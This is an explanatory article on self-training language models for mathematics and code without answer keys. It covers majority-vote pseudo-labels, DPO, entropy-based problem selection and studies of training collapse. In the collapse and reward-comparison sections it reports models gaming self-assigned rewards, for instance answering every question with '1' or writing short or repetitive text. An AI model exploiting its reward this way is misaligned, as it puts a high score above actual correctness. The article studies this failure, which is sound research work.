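# How language models can choose which problems to train on when there is no answer key

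## Training on one's own answers when nothing can mark them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then train it further on particular kinds of task. For mathematics and programming, this further training usually depends on an answer key. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the attempt with a known answer or runs it against tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This is verified training, a form of reinforcement learning in which a true answer or test decides the reward.

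Self-training replaces the answer key with labels or preferences derived from the model's own outputs, then trains the model on those outputs. This is attractive because problems are easier to find than answers, and problems that nobody has solved have no answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on contest questions without using the answers. On two of their three question sets, it reached about the same peak accuracy as a model trained with the true answers. On the third, it got about three quarters of the way to that level and then collapsed, meaning that its true accuracy fell while the reward it assigned itself kept rising.

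Results like these are why the choice of problems matters. Curriculum curation means choosing, and sometimes ordering, the problems a model trains on. Without an answer key, these decisions have to be based on the model's own attempts.

### Inputs are cheap, correct outputs are not

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a software test into four parts: an input, the program, its output, and an oracle that determines whether the output is correct. The first three are usually easy to set up, but the oracle is hard.

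*Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) uses the function count_primes(n), which should return the number of primes up to n, as its example of a problem beyond a model's reach. A random number generator can supply a test input such as 10, but the matching output, 4, has to come from someone who knows that the primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. A person can work that out in a few seconds, but for an input of ten million they would need a correct prime-counting program, which is what the exercise was meant to produce.

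In software testing, it has long been easier to automate the generation of test inputs than the oracle, which decides whether a program's output is correct. An input only has to be well formed, whereas an oracle has to be right about what the particular program is meant to do. When *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveyed the field, researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades but had given far less attention to automating the oracle. In most industrial testing, a person still checked the outputs by hand. Language models can now write oracles too, but Zhang and colleagues point out that even strong models often get them wrong, and a wrong oracle can pass a faulty program.

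Mathematics has the same gap in a simpler form when a question comes without its answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the sum of the primes below 20 as an example of a checkable question. One line of code can check an attempt against the known answer, 77. Without that answer, the model can still attempt the question a hundred times, but nothing can mark the results. Code has a small advantage over mathematics here, because running a program at least shows whether it crashes.

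### One round of self-training

The mathematical version is simpler. In each round of Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the model writes 32 candidate solutions to each of 16 questions. The candidates differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A short routine extracts the final answer from each candidate and counts how often each answer occurs. The most frequent answer is called the majority answer, even if it has half the votes or fewer. It becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Candidates that end in the pseudo-label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The model is updated once on these rewards before the next 16 questions.

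The updated model then generates the next round's candidates, which determine the next round's pseudo-labels, so a mistake can reinforce itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens. When a popular wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label, training rewards the candidates that repeat it and gives correct candidates no reward, which makes the wrong answer even more common in the next round.

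Zhang and colleagues compare programs by their outputs rather than their text, because programs that look quite different can do the same thing, and a one-character change can alter what a program does. Their model first writes three short observations about a problem (for count_primes, one is a reminder that 1 is not a prime) and then five programs following each observation. They run all 15 candidates on the test inputs and measure how far each one's outputs agree with those of the others. The candidate with the most agreement becomes the preferred program in a preference pair, and one with less agreement becomes the rejected program. Each problem yields up to three pairs. The researchers had 19,764 programming problems available and ignored the reference solutions and expected outputs that came with them.

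### How the update works

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to update a model. Given a problem and one text to imitate, it adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive token of that text more probable. In self-training, the text is a candidate answer that agrees with the majority, and if that answer is wrong, the model learns to imitate an error.

Reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward trains on all the candidates. It makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage, A = r − r̄, where r is the candidate's reward and r̄ is the average reward over all candidates for that problem. When an answer key sets the rewards, r̄ estimates the pass rate, the share of the model's candidates that are correct. If the majority answer replaces the key, r̄ is only the vote share, the fraction of candidates that give that answer.

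Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for learning from human judgements, works on preference pairs. For a problem x with preferred candidate y⁺ and rejected candidate y⁻, it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model can move from the copy. The update raises the likelihood of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, and it is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In self-training, no human has judged either candidate.

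The model learns nothing from a problem if its candidates are all correct or all wrong, because every r then equals r̄ and all the advantages are zero. Lambert reports that many developers who have an answer key therefore sample, say, 16 attempts per problem before training and keep only the problems that the model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. Nobody can compute that percentage without a key.

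What one can compute is how much the candidates disagree. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. Sort the candidates into groups that give the same answer, let pⱼ be the share of candidates in group j, and take

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

If all fifteen candidates agree, the entropy is 0 bits. If ten give one answer and five give another, it is 0.92 bits. If all fifteen answers differ, it is 3.91 bits, the maximum for fifteen candidates. Zhang and colleagues apply this formula to groups of programs that behave alike and call the result code semantic entropy.

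### Four cases that look like two

Here, a problem is learnable if training on it with the model's own signal improves the model. Nobody can observe this improvement before training, so every selection method uses a proxy to estimate it.

To illustrate the difficulty of relying on proxies, suppose that some of 15 candidate programs for count_primes are correct and the rest count 1 as a prime, so they return 5 instead of 4 for the input 10.

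| Case | Outputs for input 10 | Pass rate | Vote share | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 4 fifteen times | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Divided, right majority | 4 ten times, 5 five times | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.92 |
| Divided, wrong majority | 5 ten times, 4 five times | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.92 |
| Always wrong in the same way | 5 fifteen times | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the model is always right, it has nothing left to learn from the problem. When its answers are divided and the majority is right, programs that return 4 get an advantage of +1/3 and programs that return 5 get −2/3, exactly as they would with an answer key. When the majority is wrong, the faulty programs get +1/3 and the correct ones get −2/3, so this problem's contribution to the update pushes the model towards the mistake. When the model is always wrong in the same way, reinforcement learning has no differences in reward to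 learn from and DPO cannot form a pair, but supervised fine-tuning would still reinforce the mistake.

Real candidates divide less neatly than this. When a problem is far too hard for the model, Zhang and colleagues expect many small groups of programs, each wrong in its own way, and the largest may hold only three of the fifteen programs. This case still counts as divided with a wrong majority, even if none of the fifteen is correct.

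Without an answer key, a model can compute the last two columns of the table, vote share and entropy, but not the pass rate. Vote share and entropy depend only on the sizes of the groups, which don't show which group is correct. Swapping the 4s and the 5s turns the second row into the third and leaves both numbers unchanged. The first and fourth rows match in the same way. Sampling 1,500 candidates would measure the vote share more precisely but still wouldn't show which answer is correct. Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among programs from a single model below comparison with an independently written program as a source of authority, because programs from the same model are less independent of one another. Their ranking is conceptual and isn't based on measured error rates.

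Shafayat and colleagues built their method on the observation that when a model repeatedly gives the same answer, that answer tends to be correct, so a rule based on agreement can still do well on average while misjudging individual problems. However, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* measured how often the majority answer was wrong on several benchmarks and found that this error rate rises sharply with difficulty. Agreement is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where the model has the most room to improve.

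*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues against judging problems one at a time, because each update sums the contributions of a whole batch and applies them to shared parameters. The paper finds that, at practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update for the whole batch still raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of those problems. The effects of wrong labels largely cancel when they push in unrelated directions, but not when they share a direction. So a problem with a wrong majority answer is not necessarily harmful to train on, and whether a problem is "learnable" may depend on the rest of its batch as well as on the problem itself.

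### Older versions of the question

Choosing training examples by difficulty is older than today's language models. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) formalized the idea of starting with easy examples and gradually giving more weight to harder ones until the learner is training on the full task. In one toy experiment, a simple classifier had an error rate of 16.3 percent when trained only on clean examples and 17.1 percent when noisy ones were included. Bengio and colleagues suggested that the difficult examples had confused the learner. Self-paced learning followed in 2010 and used the learner's own loss (its error on an example) to measure how easy an example was. In *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Text Classification with Few Labels*, Mukherjee and Awadallah (2020) objected that loss alone does not account for a model's uncertainty. In their setting, a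 teacher model labels unlabelled texts, a student model trains on the result, and the cycle repeats. Examples the teacher is confident about add little, while those it is unsure about may have wrong labels. They estimated this uncertainty by running the teacher several times with random parts of the network switched off. With 30 labelled texts per category, average accuracy over five data sets was 80.9 percent without self-training, 87.3 percent with ordinary self-training, and 91.0 percent when they used uncertainty both to select examples and to weight them. However, their teacher started with some true labels and only had to choose from a fixed list of categories.

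Without those labels, and with a wider range of possible answers, researchers disagree about which problems to train on. Zhang and colleagues keep problems on which most of the model's answers agree, and drop those on which the answers are unanimous or most scattered. Others prefer the problems on which the answers are most divided, because those have the most uncertainty to resolve. A third approach is to keep every problem but change the training so that doubtful pseudo-labels do less damage. Some researchers also add outside checks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a tool to verify answers, then weights the votes accordingly before counting the majority.

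## Why training on every problem can waste compute or make the model worse

The simplest policy for self-training is to use every available problem, which requires no estimate of difficulty. But if the model's candidate answers to a problem all agree, it usually learns nothing from them. If the answers differ widely, or if most of them share a mistake, training on them can make the model worse.

### When every candidate agrees

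When all the candidates agree, DPO has no pair to train on, and reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from because every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The advantage is also zero in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards plus a small constant δ. *BV-Blend* (2026) shows that when every candidate gets the same reward c, the result is (c − c)/(0 + δ) = 0.

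The model still has to write all 15 candidates, and for code, a computer has to run them. Zhang and colleagues used 19,764 problems, which at 15 candidates each comes to nearly 300,000 programs. Verified training wastes compute in the same way when every problem gets the same number of attempts, as *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) points out.

Problems like these can still affect training, because many training recipes penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines 190 mathematics problems that a small model solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. Because these problems provided no advantage to learn from, the penalty dominated the update, and training mostly kept the model close to where it was.

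A unanimous group's zero advantage also depends on subtracting the average reward. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, considers plain REINFORCE, an older method that can use the raw reward as the advantage. For problems with two possible answers and three candidates, the entire average push towards the majority answer comes from unanimous groups. Training therefore reinforces unanimous mistakes, as supervised fine-tuning does.

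### When the candidates scatter

With an answer key, a problem far beyond the model's ability only wastes compute, because every candidate earns 0. Without a key, the problem still gets a pseudo-label, which is the answer shared by the largest group of candidates. If that group holds three of the 15 candidates, the average reward is 0.2, so those three each get an advantage of +0.8 and the other twelve each get −0.2. If the group held ten, each of its candidates would get only +1/3. The update therefore reinforces each candidate in the largest group more strongly when fewer candidates agree.

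When the vote is split, the winning answer is close to arbitrary. If the model writes five faulty versions of count_primes equally often, each has a one-in-five chance of becoming the pseudo-label, and a fresh sample of 15 may well produce a different winner. Preference pairs have the same weakness, because the program with the most agreement becomes the preferred one even when hardly any others agree with it. Standard DPO doesn't give such a pair less weight.

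Sampling more candidates per problem makes the majority vote more likely to select the same answer each time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 16, 32 and 64 candidates per problem on a set of contest questions and finds that accuracy fluctuates less during training with the larger samples. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, a larger sample only makes the vote select that wrong answer more reliably.

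### How training amplifies a wrong majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far one round of training can shift a model towards its majority answer. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for verified training, and the unsupervised kind is self-training.) They start from a standard objective, which is to maximize the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Let p be the total probability of all solutions that end in the majority answer. If the reward stays fixed and training continues until it can improve the objective no further, p becomes

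p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Training multiplies the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. It does this whether or not the majority answer is correct.

Take β = 1, a wrong answer with probability 0.40, and the right answer with probability 0.35. Multiplying 0.40 by e gives 1.087, and the new total is 1.087 + 0.60 = 1.687. Dividing by that total moves the wrong answer to about 0.64 and the right one to about 0.21. Here is what happens if the same step repeats:

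| Rounds completed | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The wrong answer started only five percentage points ahead, but the pass rate fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. If the right answer had started at 40 percent instead, the pass rate would have risen to 93 percent by the same calculation.

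Real training moves more slowly than this because it usually makes one update before sampling new candidates, so p ends up somewhere between its old value and the value the formula gives. He and colleagues prove that p still converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same from round to round and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. In the limit, the model gives only the answer that was most common at the start. The gap 1 − p shrinks geometrically. If every update reached the optimum, the gap would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, or about 0.37 when β = 1.

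To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 candidates per round. The majority answers started with only 7 to 15 percent of the vote. After 50 updates they had 98.5 to 99.8 percent, and the majority answer had never changed on any of the problems. When candidates are scattered, an answer with a small share of the vote can therefore end up with nearly all of it.

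The assumption of a stable majority is less safe with fewer candidates, and He and colleagues normally use eight. In the example above, a sample of eight would contain more right answers than wrong ones about a third of the time, and many of those rounds would push the model toward the right answer. So training can sometimes overturn the initial majority. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained on 25 problems separately, with a reward based on the model's confidence in its solutions. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. That answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's existing preference.

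### Three code models trained without filtering

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that do not select problems by difficulty:

- **Self-SFT** takes the winning program for each problem and applies supervised fine-tuning to it.
- **Self-DPO** pairs winning programs with lower-scoring ones and applies standard DPO.
- **PFPO** (pseudo feedback preference optimization) takes the most common output for each test input and treats it as the expected output. It then prefers programs that pass more of these pseudo-tests, again using DPO.

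The table shows the model's base score, averaged over a group of programming benchmarks, and how much each method changed it. The score is the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Base score | Self-SFT | Self-DPO | PFPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 34.52 | −6.78% | −2.29% | −1.54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 61.58 | −5.91% | −2.35% | −2.97% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.56 | −2.25% | +0.31% | +0.89% |

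Seven of the nine results are worse than no training. On DeepSeek-Coder, Self-DPO used 46,734 training examples and PFPO used 42,278, and both made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which filters the problems first, improved all three models.

Self-SFT did worst every time. One likely reason is that it also trains on unanimous mistakes, which DPO skips. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the two DPO methods did slightly better than the base model. Zhang and colleagues write that Self-DPO fails to outperform the base models, but in their results it scored 0.22 points higher here. A gain that small could be chance, even though each figure averages three runs. Training would plausibly harm the strongest model least, since its majority answers should be right more often. But three models are too few to establish this, and they differ in more than accuracy.

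### Collapse in longer training

These code models learned from candidates sampled before training began. Shafayat and colleagues' method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), instead uses majority voting to produce new pseudo-labels after every update.

They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 hard contest problems. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 400 to 600 updates. At 16 problems per update, that is roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so the decline began before the model had gone through the set once. The self-assigned reward then jumped while accuracy fell. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every question with 1, alongside some incoherent text. This maximizes the reward, because candidates that always give the same answer always agree.

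*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports the same outcome for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. About 2.4 percent of the questions have the answer 1, so by the end the model was right only by coincidence.

He and colleagues' formula doesn't explain why every problem should end up with the same answer. It moves each problem towards its own majority answer, and those differ. Ding attributes the common answer to the parameters that problems share. In Ding's simplified model with two possible answers, the preference on problem i is

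zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ is specific to the problem, v is common to all of them, and λ sets how strongly v affects each one. A general inclination towards a particular number would be part of v. Each uᵢ learns from one problem, but v learns from every problem at once. While the model is still unsure of many answers, a small accidental tilt in v tends to grow. If it grows enough before the individual problems settle, it pulls them all to the same side. Ding also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and putting it back caused collapse again. The theory was less successful at forecasting individual runs. It could rank them by risk, but it underestimated how often they would collapse.

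*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that wrong majority answers make the model worse. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics in three ways: with true answers, with majority-vote pseudo-labels, and with majority-vote pseudo-labels after masking the wrong ones. With all the pseudo-labels, performance improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, but it stayed stable when the wrong ones were masked. The pseudo-labels had also been getting less accurate before the sharp decline began. Masking the wrong pseudo-labels required the true answers, so it isn't a usable remedy without an answer key.

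### Better tuning and other rewards

He and colleagues found that tuning could delay collapse but not prevent it. They varied the randomness of sampling, the number of candidates per problem, the size of the batches used for each update, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With majority voting on DAPO, the smallest batches led to collapse within 20 steps. With 32 candidates per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight or fewer it remained stable for a full pass through the data. More candidates identify the majority more consistently, which also makes the model train towards it faster. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

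They also compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. Accuracy typically rose and then fell, but the failures looked different:

| Reward | What scores well | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common answer | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual loss of accuracy |
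| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Solutions become too short |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Tokens that are likely on average | Repetitive text |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution. Each is at most 1, so extra tokens can only lower the product, and the model learns to write short solutions. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the advantage of short solutions but lets the model raise its reward by adding predictable repetition. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly and did not collapse within one pass. SRT shows that this slow decline can still end in complete collapse, at least for majority voting.

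### Why training on everything sometimes works

Training on every problem can work well at first. In He and colleagues' main experiment, majority-vote training matched or exceeded training with true answers on three benchmarks early in training. Shafayat and colleagues found the same pattern.

One possible explanation is that wrong labels within a batch cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues describe. On five models, they compared the update from majority voting with the update that true answers would produce from the same candidates. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction. They also trained one of these models and tracked 66 difficult test problems on which the majority answer was initially wrong. After 20 updates, the majority was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. The model had not trained on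 these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

He and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on 32 problems, nearly all with a wrong majority. The model's pseudo-labels for those problems stayed wrong, but its scores on two other benchmarks improved. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports the opposite outcome for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong there too, but accuracy fell to zero as the vote share approached 1. Both training sets were small, so small size alone doesn't make it safe to train on wrong majorities.

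Wilson and colleagues' result also has limits. Their training runs used one model, and the main comparison stopped at 20 updates, when true answers were already ahead. On a test set of 500 mathematics problems, the share with a correct majority answer rose from 74.7 to 84.5 percent with true answers, but only to 77.2 percent with majority voting. Wilson and colleagues also found that the effect of wrong labels depended on whether the errors were related. When they made about 20 percent of the labels wrong at random, the expected update kept its direction, with a cosine of about 1 to the correct update. When they chose a similar number of wrong labels by response length, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31 percent of labels wrong and chosen the same way, the cosine was negative, so the update pointed away from the correct direction.

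A growing habit of answering 1 would be a shared error of this kind. Early success and later collapse may therefore be two stages of one process, in which mistakes start out unrelated and gradually become correlated. Wilson and colleagues found that errors accumulated slightly faster over nine updates than unrelated errors would, but they didn't follow a run through to collapse, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

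How soon the harm appears depends heavily on the data and the model. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed during its first pass through DAPO, but only after more than two passes through the easier MATH set. On 919 older AIME questions, it did about as well for ten passes as it did when trained with true answers. Qwen3-14B-Base, the largest model in any of these experiments, was stable on MATH, collapsed on DAPO, and had mixed results on AIME.

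He and colleagues trained several models on DAPO and measured how often the majority-vote reward for a candidate matched its true reward. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and the match rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B was close to zero by step 200. For a model of the same size that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned for reasoning, the rate stayed above 80 percent throughout. Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable well before its 1.7-billion-parameter counterpart, so larger models were not safer. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from verified training. He and colleagues argue that this is because the confidence of the slower-collapsing models was a better guide to correctness from the start.

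## How a model's own outputs show which problems it finds hard

Researchers have tried to estimate a problem's difficulty from a model's own attempts. Some methods use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Others compare the text of several attempts or, for code, the results of running them.

| Signal | What it measures | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative log-likelihood | How improbable the written text was under the model | One candidate and its token probabilities |
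| Token-level entropy | How evenly probability was spread over possible next tokens | One candidate and the probabilities of the alternatives at each step |
| Vote share | The fraction of candidates that give the majority answer | Several candidates with comparable answers |
| Semantic entropy | How widely candidates spread over different meanings | Several candidates and a second model to compare them |
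| Crash rate | The fraction of candidate programs that crash | Several programs and somewhere to run them |
| Code semantic entropy | How widely programs spread over different behaviours | Several programs and a set of test inputs |

### Token probabilities

For a candidate y with L tokens, the negative log-likelihood is

NLL(y) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem and yₜ is the token at position t. It is zero if every token had probability 1, and it rises as the text becomes less probable. It also rises with length. A program of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a total probability of only 0.13 and an NLL of 2.01. Researchers therefore often divide by L, which gives 0.01 here.

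Token-level entropy takes account of the tokens the model could have written as well as the one it did write. If πₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t, the average over the candidate is

TE(y) = −(1/L) Σₜ Σᵥ πₜ(v) log πₜ(v)

Both signals mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the solution. If a model is equally likely to name a variable "count" or "total", that choice adds log 2 to the NLL, although the program does the same thing either way.

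A program's raw probability may be a poor indicator of whether it is correct. In an example from *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025), three correct programs from GPT-3.5 had log-probabilities between −582 and −624. Three wrong programs for the same problem, from a weaker model, CodeGen, had log-probabilities of −443, −850 and −918. The most probable of the six programs was therefore wrong, though probabilities from two different models aren't strictly comparable.

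### Grouping answers by meaning

Vote share avoids the wording problem where answers are easy to compare, as with the final number in a mathematics solution. Free text is harder, because two sentences can express the same answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy for this case. They add up the probabilities of all the answers that share a meaning c, then take the entropy over meanings:

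SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) log p(c|x)

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50 percent of the time, "Rome" 40 percent and "London" 10 percent. The entropy of its answers is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings falls to 0.33.

Kuhn and colleagues group answers by meaning, using a smaller language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Two answers go in the same group only if each implies the other in the context of the question. On a set of trivia questions, with ten sampled answers per question, the answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong.

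This kind of comparison works badly for code. Two versions of count_primes might differ by only two characters, with one looping over range(2, n) and the other over range(2, n+1). A Python range stops just before its final value, so the first version never checks n itself. For n = 11, the first returns 4 and the second returns 5. Zhang and colleagues cite the change from range(n) to range(n+1) as an example of what text-based grouping tends to miss.

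*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the weakness on three programming languages. The text-comparison model put nearly all the programs for a problem into one group, whether or not they did the same thing. As a result, semantic entropy was close to zero for almost every problem and carried little information about which programs were correct.

### Code semantic entropy step by step

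Zhang and colleagues' method, which groups programs by their outputs, has five steps:

1. Run every candidate on the same test inputs and record its outputs in order.
2. Drop candidates that fail to compile or that crash on every input. If fewer than three remain, drop the problem.
3. Put two programs in the same group only if their recorded outputs match on every input.
4. Compute the entropy H of the group sizes among the survivors, using natural logarithms.
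5. Rescale over the whole pool of problems, so that the lowest entropy becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min).

The result depends on the test inputs. The two versions of count_primes above return the same number whenever n is not prime, so a test on 8, 9 and 10 would put them in one group. Adding 11 would separate them. Using more inputs makes this kind of error less likely but can't rule it out. As *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes, no general procedure can determine whether two programs agree on every possible input, so the comparison has to rely on a finite set of inputs.

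In this example of the entropy calculation, 12 of 15 candidates remain after step 2. Entropy is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural, and one nat equals 1.44 bits. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical pool that also contains a problem on which all the programs behave the same way, with entropy 0, and one on which all 15 behave differently from one another, with entropy 2.71.

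| Group sizes | Vote share | Entropy (nats) | Rescaled entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 3 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 6 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Twelve groups of 1 | 0.08 | 2.48 | 0.92 |

Entropy ranks the even split as more settled than the case with a clear majority, while vote share ranks them the other way round. They differ because entropy depends on the whole distribution, so the third and fourth most common behaviours raise it even when the majority is large. Entropy's ranking seems wrong for self-training, since the pseudo-label in a 6–6 split is a coin toss. The ranking can also affect which problems a filter keeps. For two of their three models, Zhang and colleagues keep problems with rescaled entropy below 0.3. Under the assumptions above, that cutoff would keep the even split and narrowly exclude the 8–3–1 case, whose unrounded value is 0.304.

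Another difficulty is that crashes lower the maximum possible entropy. If 12 of the 15 programs crash and the other three all behave differently, the entropy is only ln 3, or 1.10 nats, which rescales to 0.41. That is less than half the value for twelve survivors that all behave differently, although no two survivors agree in either case. Dividing each problem's entropy by the logarithm of its number of survivors would give both cases a score of 1.

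Other researchers keep programs that crash instead of dropping them. Sharma and David put each invalid program in its own group. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) groups programs that fail with the same error. If the three dropped programs in the 8–3–1 example were included, the entropy would rise from 0.82 to 1.38 nats if each had its own group, or to 1.16 if all three failed with the same error and were grouped together. A threshold chosen for one of these rules therefore won't carry over to another.

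### How well the signals track the true pass rate

Zhang and colleagues used the expected outputs they had withheld from training to calculate the pass rate of each of their nearly 20,000 problems, then compared these rates with the signals. The table gives Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A useful measure of difficulty should correlate strongly and negatively with the pass rate.

| Signal | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder | CodeLlama |
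| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code semantic entropy | −0.717 | −0.712 | −0.327 |
| Text-based semantic entropy | −0.287 | −0.275 | −0.265 |
| Crash rate | −0.261 | −0.270 | −0.344 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −0.353 | −0.054 | +0.084 |
| Token-level entropy | −0.364 | −0.033 | +0.078 |

On the two stronger models, code semantic entropy correlates with pass rates much more strongly than the other signals do. A straight-line fit would account for about 51 percent of the variation in pass rates on both models (the square of the correlation), but only 11 percent on CodeLlama. Crash rate does slightly better on CodeLlama. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to write programs with syntax errors or runtime crashes, which make failure easy to detect. The two token-based signals correlate slightly in the wrong direction on CodeLlama, where less probable programs had slightly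 higher pass rates.

Part of the correlation for code semantic entropy follows from arithmetic. If each input has only one correct output, all correct programs fall into the same group, so a pass rate of 1 forces the entropy to 0, and when 12 programs all behave differently, at most one can be right. The programs may still share a bug when entropy is low, and a correlation over the whole pool doesn't show how often this happens.

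Zhang and colleagues also report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC). This is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen unsolvable problem as harder than a randomly chosen solvable one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three solvable problems have entropies of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 and two unsolvable ones have 1.2 and 2.4, the signal orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.83.

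Code semantic entropy predicted whether a problem was solvable with an AUC of up to 0.804. Crash rate again did best on CodeLlama, where the token-based signals were barely better than guessing. But Zhang and colleagues count a problem as solvable if its pass rate is above zero, so a problem with one correct program and 14 that share a mistake counts, even though its pseudo-label would be wrong. The AUC therefore measures how well entropy finds problems the model can sometimes solve, which is easier than finding those where its majority answer is right. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on problems chosen by four of these signals, and code semantic entropy gave the best results on all three models.

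### Other tests of disagreement as a sign of error

Sharma and David had already tested the idea on a smaller scale, with five programs per problem. They compared programs by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular inputs, and looked for an input on which two programs differ. The correlation between GPT-3.5's uncertainty and the share of tests its top program passed was −0.56 on easy problems, −0.52 on medium ones and −0.49 on hard ones. For CodeGen, it was only −0.24 on easy problems. Counting every program equally worked about as well as weighting them by probability, so the method doesn't need access to token probabilities.

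Zhang and colleagues' formula differs from Shannon entropy because it adds up −log p over the groups without multiplying each term by p, so rare groups count the most. In the CodeGen example, one program held 99.95 percent of the probability, and the formula gave an uncertainty of 7.4, while Shannon entropy would have been about 0.005 nats. The results support using disagreement in general more than they support this exact formula.

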